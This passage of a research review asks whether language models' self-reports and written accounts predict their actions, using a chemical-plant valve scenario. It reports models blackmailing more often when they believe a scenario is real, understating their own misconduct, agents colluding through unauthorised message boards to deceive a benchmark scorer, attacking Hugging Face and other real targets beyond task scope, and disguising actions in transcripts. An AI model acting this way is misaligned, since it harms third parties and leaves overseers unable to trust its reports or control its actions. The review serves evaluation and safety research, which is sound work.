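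*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can predict an opponent's next move in words and still fail to adapt their own play to it. This case is closer to a schema because the prediction describes events. It shows that a gap between text and action can arise without any refusal, which is a reason to test schemas against actions. However, it does not show how large the gap would be for a spill.

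The design of the matched tests applies here better than their numerical results do. An analyst could write 100 control-room situations, some with real leaks and some with false alarms. In one condition, the model would continue an account of each situation several times without tools. In another, it would get the same situations with commands it can use to operate the alarm and the valve. A third condition, borrowed from Rodríguez and colleagues, would show the model the commands but still ask for an account, to test whether seeing them changes what it writes.

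The analyst then counts how often the model itself leaves the valve open in situations where most of its accounts have the operator close it. This rate is the counterpart of conditioned divergence and, like it, must be compared with the rate in the remaining situations. Otherwise, a model that always closes the valve would look faithful to any account in which the valve closes. If the model leaves the valve open in 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, its accounts are a useful guide to this decision. If the figures are 45% and 50%, they are almost useless.

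The operator in the accounts should also have the same instructions as the model in the control room, because a careful model can still write about a negligent operator. Making the operator an AI system with the same task would bring the accounts closer to the control-room test, and asking the model what it would do itself would bring them closer still. A single decision doesn't show how a model responds as a leak develops, which only a longer simulation can test.

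## Models' predictions of their own behaviour

An analyst can ask a model what it would do with the valve. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement of how it would behave. If self-reports were reliable, the analyst would not need a schema or a simulated plant. A 2024 study gave some reason to think self-reports could be reliable.

### Predicting a single answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models hypothetical questions about how they would respond to a prompt. For example, a model had to name the second character of the response it would give to "Near the summits of Mount", without writing the response first. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers then ran the prompt by itself to see what the model wrote.

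Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested how well it predicted its behaviour on new sets of prompts. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. To see whether the examples alone explained such results, they also trained a second model on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B's answers correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time. With the roles reversed, Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o's answers. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

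In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to prompts that included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. They concluded that a model has some access to its own tendencies that another model lacks.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that inherent differences between two models could produce the same advantage. Llama may learn to predict Llama's behaviour more easily than GPT-4o does, without introspecting, because it starts with the same training as the model it is predicting. The result of the test with changed behaviour is harder to explain this way.

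Even if models do have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour, it may not extend to the valve. Models did no better than simple guessing when the response was long, for example when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

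### One condition, from question to score

The analyst needs to know how often a model would leave the valve open, and in which kinds of leak. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*. They divided each of nine behavioural evaluations into kinds of situation, called conditions, and measured how often a model took a particular action in each.

In their evaluation of sycophancy, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model gives up. If it gets 15 economics questions right and gives up six of those answers, its rate for economics is 40%.

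Blandfort and Pawar described this exchange to the model and asked how many times in 100 such situations it would change its answer. As a control, they asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% about itself for every subject, and in the published example it also answered 0% about AI assistants. In another version, the model saw the actual test items and made a prediction for each one, and the researchers averaged these predictions by subject.

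They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. If $\hat y_i$ is the predicted rate in condition $i$ and $y_i$ the measured rate, with bars for averages, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Suppose a controller faces four kinds of leak and leaves the valve open in 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of cases respectively, but predicts 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is 1, although the predictions are 32.5 percentage points too low on average. A controller that predicts 0% for all four kinds doesn't rank them, and Blandfort and Pawar would give it a score of zero.

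Llama's self-reports on sycophancy therefore scored zero. Its predictions scored +0.20 when it was given the exact items. The average of other models' measured rates scored +0.37 without any input from Llama.

### What the controls took away

The nine evaluations covered exam accuracy, sycophancy, demographic bias, reward hacking (here, picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points), lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviour. The twelve entries were six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of the three with and without reasoning. These were the average correlations:

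| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
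| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Stand-in scenarios | The model's responses to them | +0.14 |
| Other models' test results | Their average measured rate | +0.53 |

Measured rates are only estimates, so even a perfect predictor's correlation with them would fall short of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest possible correlation for each model and evaluation, and left out cases where the measurements were too noisy or the behaviour never varied. With the exact items, self-predictions typically reached 27% of the maximum. Repeated predictions agreed closely, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the low scores.

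The increase from +0.04 to +0.24 may not come from self-knowledge that the model can use once it has enough detail. If it did, the model should do worse when the question is about AI agents in general. It did slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance. However, the description still addressed the model as "you", so it may have imagined itself in the situation either way. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the text around the test items in the third person for the six smaller models. The correlations were +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the one about a typical assistant.

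Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at +0.35, but this comparison favours the other models because averaging several sets of answers removes some of their individual errors. It is fairer to compare one model's answers with each model's behaviour in turn. On average, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and almost as strongly, at +0.25, with the behaviour of the other models.

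A model's past results also helped predict its behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models tested, made better predictions from them than the model itself did.

The highest figure, +0.53, comes from actual measurements of other models, so self-reports don't have to beat it to be useful. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there is to know about one model in particular. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise allows, the model-specific share of the measurable variation is

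$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r_{\text{pool}}=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, for example, the share is about 56%. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, so a model that fails to predict its own accuracy there has missed very little. The share was about 97% for forbidden actions by an airline's booking agent, but the model saw only the opening of each conversation and may have failed to predict its actions because long conversations are hard to forecast.

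The evaluation of demographic bias, which covers decisions about loans, jobs and parole, is the best single test of self-knowledge because about three quarters of the measurable variation is specific to the model and the model is given the whole question. The correlation was +0.26 whether the model was asked about itself or about AI agents in general.

The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items kept a partial correlation of +0.12 with the models' own behaviour, mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. But a model could also achieve this by reading the items differently from the other models in the sample.

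The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller ones. The difference was +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so the leading models' self-reports could still be modestly better.

### Stand-in scenarios

Blandfort and Pawar also tried predicting models' behaviour by watching them instead of asking them. For each condition, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scenarios from a short description. The model under test responded to each scenario twice, and another model judged whether it had taken the action. The prediction was the share of responses in which it had.

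This method is the closest in the study to schema recovery, because both count what happens across many samples. But here the tested model makes its own decision in a situation that another model wrote, whereas in schema recovery it would write an account of a spill, including both the situation and the operator's decision. The results therefore show how well a model's decisions in invented situations predict its decisions in the situations that matter. Predicting those decisions from its accounts of an operator would require a larger extrapolation.

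The average correlation was only +0.14. It was −0.15 on reward hacking, about zero on exam accuracy, and +0.56 on agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios from Anthropic in which a model working for a company can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. On these scenarios, the stand-ins did better than other models' measured behaviour (+0.30) and the model's own predictions from the exact items (+0.18).

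Oddly, the stand-ins did worse on this evaluation, at +0.27, when GPT-5.5 could see the original prompts than when it had only the description. With the prompts, it copied their email inbox format but usually left out the combination of circumstances that had led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all of its versions of the lethal scenario, even though the original had produced the harmful choice in up to 85% of samples. With only the description, GPT-5.5 presented the decision directly. For the valve, a bare choice between stopping production and risking a release might be a better stand-in than a realistic control room.

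The result deserves some trust because Blandfort and Pawar fixed their settings in advance and did no tuning on this evaluation. The 95% interval, from +0.46 to +0.68, is also well above zero, but it reflects only the variation between seven entries, two of which were DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. All seven responded to the same generated scenarios, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with new scenarios. The other five entries never misbehaved in the original scenarios, so there was no misbehaviour to predict.

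The 24 conditions are variants of three situations: blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. A method that ranked these three in the right order could get much of the correlation without distinguishing the variants of each. The scenarios had been public since 2025, so GPT-5.5 may have recognised them from the description.

The method gave inconsistent results elsewhere too. Showing GPT-5.5 the exact items raised the correlation by 0.22 on the development data. Blandfort and Pawar predicted in writing that this would happen again on the test data, but there the correlation changed by −0.01. One strong result out of nine is a good reason to try stand-ins for accidents, but not enough to assume they would work.

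### Flattering answers

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from descriptions gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models working from descriptions gave themselves rates 7 points higher.

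Models often seem to answer with a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what they would do, and with an estimated frequency when asked what a typical assistant would do. In a test with the smaller models, 72% of individual answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about an assistant.

Describing a behaviour more plainly can lower a model's estimate of how likely it is to engage in it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero when the question explained that it meant picking a wrong answer for points. A forced choice asks in which of two situations the model is more likely to take the action, so the model can answer without predicting that it would take the action in either. This format reached +0.22 from descriptions alone, compared with +0.04 for the direct question.

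Telling the model to be neutral may not help. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that instructions to be neutral and unbiased did little to reduce a related bias, models' tendency to favour themselves.

Asking about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement from 19 percentage points to 7, but did not make individual predictions more accurate. The mean absolute error was 0.27 for the general question and 0.25 for the question about the model itself. On reward hacking, the self-reports were 2 points too low on average, while the answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. An analyst who switches to the general question to avoid self-flattering answers may get an estimate that is too high.

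### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, training might supply it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much more often they endorse a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", a harmless tendency. All four became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85).

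Training also made some models behave more like the others, which makes them easier for anyone to predict. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but the correlation between the average of other models' answers, which excludes Gemma's, and Gemma's behaviour also rose by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect new self-knowledge, and there was no consistent gain across the other evaluations.

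Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model can learn to predict its answer to one prompt without learning how it tends to behave across many.

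Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single response forms in the activations while the model processes the prompt, so training can link the model's report to information already there. A rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any one pass through the network. They have not tested this explanation, but it could be tested by probing a model's activations for its own rates.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour, and also training its behaviour to fit its descriptions. For example, if a controller describes itself as always closing the valve, developers could train it until it always does. They would still need to test the controller in situations unlike those used in training.

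### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they choose. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models. They asked 23 questions about general principles, with ten wordings of each, and then gave the models specific choices. Their simplest measure of the gap for a principle $A$ is

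$$D=\left|P(A\mid\text{context})-P(A)\right|.$$

If a model endorses a principle under nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half of the specific cases, $D$ is 0.4. The average $D$ was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these gaps may come from how the questions were paired. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. The specific version cast the model as Peter and had it choose between two women. A model can hold one view about people in general and give Peter another preference without contradicting itself. Another pair had the model say whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. The specific choices were also only answers about imagined situations, so the study compares two kinds of text.

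*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they picked, which made their choices more consequential. The models had stable preferences. For example, they chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model asked about its preferences might not mention that it avoids such questions.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models' preferences for some entities over others predicted their donation advice, refusals and task performance. Earlier experiments had often told models how to act, which made it hard to separate preference from obedience. Blandfort and Pawar cite Slama and Souly's study among those in which stated preferences or values predict behaviour in particular settings. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task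 led to a donation, the recipient affected how long models persisted with it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to their answers. The rankings predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy on average, but the preferences failed to act as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also fitted preferences to models' answers, then compared the predicted outcomes with the actual ones in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own payoff.

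### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is explained by how close the question is to the behaviour. A ranking fitted to paired choices predicts more paired choices very well, but this shows stability more than faithfulness to behaviour, because the format stays the same. When the researchers changed the task, the preferences predicted behaviour much less well. With training, Llama improved greatly on single responses but hardly at all on rates, which is the clearest evidence that closeness matters.

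The accuracy of a model's prediction also depends on whether the answer would reflect badly on it. Naming a favourite charity does not, but predicting a high rate of lying or misusing tools does. Studies of harmless preferences may therefore find a closer match between predictions and behaviour than studies of misconduct, even with the same models. The forced-choice results suggest that models' answers reveal more about their behaviour when the question doesn't require them to admit misconduct, although choosing between two situations may also be easier than estimating a percentage.

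The studies differ most in what they count as success. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier work, whether it found a match or a gap, had no baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model. A stated preference can predict a model's behaviour just because most models share both the preference and the behaviour. Slama and colleagues could therefore be right that preferences predict behaviour in some settings, even if Blandfort and Pawar are right that models' statements contain little information about the particular model. Applying the generic-subject control to donation advice would show how much of the prediction depends on the model's own preferences.

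The knowledge that models share about AI agents in general is enough if an analyst wants to know which kinds of leak are most likely to lead an AI controller to keep the plant running. But suppose the analyst has to choose between two models, one that leaves the valve open in 5% of serious leaks and one that does so in 40%. If both predict 5% for themselves because that is what they expect of AI agents, the analyst can't tell from their answers which one is safer.

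## Simulated crises and real incidents

In a crisis simulation, a model makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The same is true of a controller running a plant during a chemical spill. Most published simulations concern war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Those models are now old, and a newer study is more useful here because its models had to write down what they expected and intended before they acted.

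### Forecast, announcement and action

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. Every turn had the same steps:

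1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced an intended action to the opponent and privately chose an action, which could be a different one.

The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis but gave the models only descriptions in words.

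Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 managed 72–75%, and Gemini 50%. Claude's rate depended heavily on how extreme the action was:

| Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and later going further than announced. The table may exaggerate the pattern, though, because it groups turns by the action taken. An action near the top of the scale leaves little room for a more extreme announcement, so most mismatches there have to be actions that exceed the announcement. Grouping the turns by announcement would avoid this and be more useful to an analyst, who knows what the model has announced but not what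 it will do.

A match rate also needs a baseline. If announcements and actions were unrelated, they would still agree by chance at the rate

$$\sum_a P(\text{announces }a)\,P(\text{does }a).$$

Suppose a plant controller can only close a valve or keep running, and that it announces running in 80% of turns and chooses running in 80% of turns. Even if its announcements and choices were unrelated, they would match by chance in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of turns, so a match rate of 70% would be barely better than chance. With 30 actions the chance rate should be much lower, unless a model uses only a few of them most of the time.

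Some mismatches between announcements and actions may not have been chosen by the model. To imitate miscommunication and technical failure, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, which happened at least once in 86% of games. At the end of Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, the model announced 725 and chose 725, but a random accident raised the action to 1,000, which is all-out war. Scores for such games should be based on the action the model chose.

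The announcements were also public and the rules allowed bluffing, so a false announcement may be a deliberate move rather than a failed prediction, as a false self-report would be. In one turn, Claude announced nuclear posturing (175) but chose a strategic nuclear threat (850), and acknowledged in its private explanation that it was escalating sharply. The explanation matched the action better than the announcement did, but Claude wrote it while making the choice, so it was hardly a prediction.

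Even so, this is close to the ideal test of whether a model's text predicts its actions. The model states its expectations about another actor and its own intention, then acts, and its action changes the next turn. To complete the test, the analyst would have the model write accounts of similar crises before the first game and recover a schema from them. In every turn, a separate copy of the model would also privately predict what the player will do, because asking the player for this prediction could change its move.

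### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. The median of its highest actions was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. An analyst who had watched only the games without a deadline would have expected restraint in the others.

In simulated crises, models sometimes underestimated how far their opponents would escalate. Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, but Claude still made a decisive error. In the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn game, it was close to victory and took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, yet it still forecast a milder action. Models were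 also weak at anticipating other actors when they predicted recorded events.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. GPT-5.2 also played only a dozen games. The reversal is still large enough to suggest that an accident test should vary time pressure. A controller that closes the valve promptly on a quiet night might leave it open when a delivery is due within the hour.

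No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they see every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The models may also have been less cautious because they knew this was a game. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts presumably also knew that their crisis was simulated, so this knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for those older models.

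### When a model says the situation is real

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour in scenarios is weaker evidence of how it will act in real use.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, the source of the blackmail scenarios that Blandfort and Pawar used, suggests how large the difference could be. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test.

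If a model takes a share $q$ of scenarios to be real, and behaves differently in the two cases, researchers will measure

$$r=q\,r_{\text{real}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{test}}.$$

With Anthropic's two rates and a $q$ of 10%, the result is 11.4%. The rate in actual use could be almost five times as high, because the model would correctly believe that most situations are real.

This calculation assumes that the model's belief caused the difference, which the comparison does not establish. The model's own reasoning determined which group each run fell into, so whatever led it to conclude "this is real" in some runs may also have led it towards blackmail. It may also have called the situation real because it was playing its part in the story. A better experiment would randomly add or remove cues that a scenario is artificial and compare the blackmail rates. Even then, a model might notice a cue without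 mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it takes the people in the scenario to be fictional. Analysts therefore cannot assume that real conduct will be worse than test conduct and adjust the figures upwards. Nor can they rely on good conduct in tests alone. In a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

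A model may act differently in a test than in a real emergency, and its accounts of a leak may not show this. The analyst could request accounts of two AI controllers, one that believes the leak is a drill and one that believes it is real. If both controllers close the valve in the accounts, but the model itself closes it only when it believes the leak is a drill, the schema leaves out the most important difference in the model's behaviour.

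### Simulated attacks beyond the permitted scope

In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published simulations of what models do when they are able to exceed a task's limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models with the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly restrict the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

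Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These requests are among the few texts in these studies in which a model names an action before taking it, so a supervisor who reads them could use them as a warning. But a model may also attack without asking, since GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for permission and still attacked in some runs.

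AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results, because Astra may have noticed signs that its environment was artificial and behaved differently as a result. AISI therefore concludes only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because the overall rate of violations can fall while one kind becomes more common. For example, a controller could obey operating limits more often but also switch off the alarm more often.

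Other simulations measure what models can do when instructed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test published in December in which two Astra models took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Astra models' success shows that an analyst can no longer count on such a network to stop them, although the test had no human defenders and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models were told to take control, so the result does not show that they would try it unasked.

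### What the agents in the Hugging Face breach wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own tools, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

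*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

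The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution by the permitted method, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found how to produce the answers the benchmark accepts. But they had concluded from the paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they searched for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

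Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the aims of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several aims:

| Aim found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
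| Carrying out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task concerned | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, labelled each attacker with one primary aim. It labelled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to get solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they did not have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact counts are doubtful. Most of the agents' messages to one another in the days before the attack were about deceiving the scorer, which supports the general picture.

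The mistaken belief about the scorer is the sort of expectation a recovered schema should reveal. If the same model's accounts of similar tests had regularly included a scorer that reads transcripts, an analyst could have known of the belief in advance. But an agent that expected a strict scorer could have reported that its task was impossible, so the analyst would also need to know what the agents were prepared to do to pass.

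The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset. The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto. Such restraint was rare, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

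In these records, what an agent wanted predicted its next steps much better than what it considered permissible. An analyst should expect the same when reading accounts of a spill. For example, the controller may acknowledge that silencing the alarm is against the rules and silence it anyway.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable as records of actions either. In about 7% of them, agents had disguised some of their actions, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only in small trials. In an accident simulation, the record of the valve's position should therefore come from a system that the model cannot reach.

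### Real targets and uncertain beliefs

AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July 2026, while it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise open-source software.

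AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, that belief may have made the attack more likely. If it knew they were real, it was willing to harm them to complete a task. Its actions would look the same in both cases, but the first calls for a clearer boundary between test and reality, while the second calls for changing the model's priorities.

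Unclear instructions may have contributed. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the same tests, notes that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's explanation was that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. AISI followed up on 23 October with an inquiry into why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

A single incident cannot show how much the instructions mattered, because nobody knows what the agents would have done with clearer ones. The September simulations could test this by changing the instructions and running the scenario again. Astra still attacked occasionally when the instructions were clearer, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain its behaviour. But Astra is a different model from Mythos 5, so this is little evidence about the July incident.

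Other cases came to light in the same months. Help Net Security's September report mentions that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations, and that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal. Such reports show that these incidents can happen outside a simulation, but not how often, because they omit incidents that nobody noticed and the number of runs without an incident.

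### Would earlier texts have given a warning?

Wijk and colleagues set out to answer seven questions, but did not ask whether the models' earlier accounts or self-reports had predicted the attack, so their investigation provides no evidence either way. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants such inquiries to examine both.

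Earlier behaviour did give a warning. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. AISI also found information from past incidents valuable for assessing a model, but it considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to detect failures that no earlier model has shown. Schemas would be most useful for detecting such failures, if they could predict them.

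This can no longer be tested on the main model in the breach, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available and could still write accounts of agents that face an impossible test. Models trained since the summer are less suitable, because their training data may include reports of the breach, which they could retell.

The analyst would also have to include situations that did not lead to an incident. Suppose that 20 of 100 situations led to one, and that a forbidden action in the model's accounts counts as a warning. If the accounts had contained warnings for 16 of those 20 situations and for 60 of the other 80, only 16 of the 76 warnings (21%) would have been right, hardly more than the 20% expected from picking situations at random. With 8 false warnings instead of 60, two thirds would have been right.

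The choice of situations matters as much as their number. The Hugging Face agents had tasks they could not complete and plenty of time, and hundreds of other agents were already breaking the rules. Testing one plant controller at a time, on leaks it can stop, will not show how it behaves in those circumstances. Sixty accounts of a spill with a single operator would not show this either.

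## Use in audits

An audit of a language model is a structured investigation of what the model knows and how it tends to behave, done to inform a decision about its use. Suppose a chemical company wants a model to write emergency guidance for its staff and later to operate its valves, while the model's developer is deciding whether to release it to the public. These decisions depend on whether the model describes hazards correctly, whether it knows things that could help an attacker, and whether it would act harmfully itself.

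### Guidance, knowledge and conduct

A recovered schema is direct evidence about the model's guidance because it describes the texts that staff will read, so the auditor doesn't need to establish what the model believes. Suppose 55 of 60 pieces of guidance have staff call the fire brigade only after the evacuation. Someone who reads one piece may take the late call for a slip, but an auditor who counts them can see that the model nearly always advises it. The auditor can then compare the schema with the site's emergency plan and with accident records. The sample should contain the kinds of text that staff will request, because a model that gets the order right in an essay may get it wrong in a checklist.

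The same schema is much weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge. Event schemas leave out particulars, which are usually what an attacker lacks. A complete attack schema may contain only what newspapers have already printed. A missing step does not show that the model lacks the knowledge either, because the model may have refused to write about that step. At most, specialists can use the schema to identify which stages the model describes fully enough to be worth testing.

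A schema can only give the auditor hypotheses about the model's own behaviour. If the operators in the accounts leave the valve open whenever a delivery is due, the auditor has a reason to put the model in that situation, but does not yet know what it will do there.

### Models with planted secrets

Auditing methods are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore train models to have a hidden behaviour or piece of knowledge, so that they can check whether others discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward in unintended ways and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. In another exercise that year, auditors who could see only the models' inputs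 and outputs failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted knowledge in models instead of an objective. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions in its prompt, and one answered as though it knew the user's gender. All three had also learned to deny having this knowledge. Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models used them. For example, they gave the gender model two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. All three models did about as well on their tests as the original models did when told the secret.

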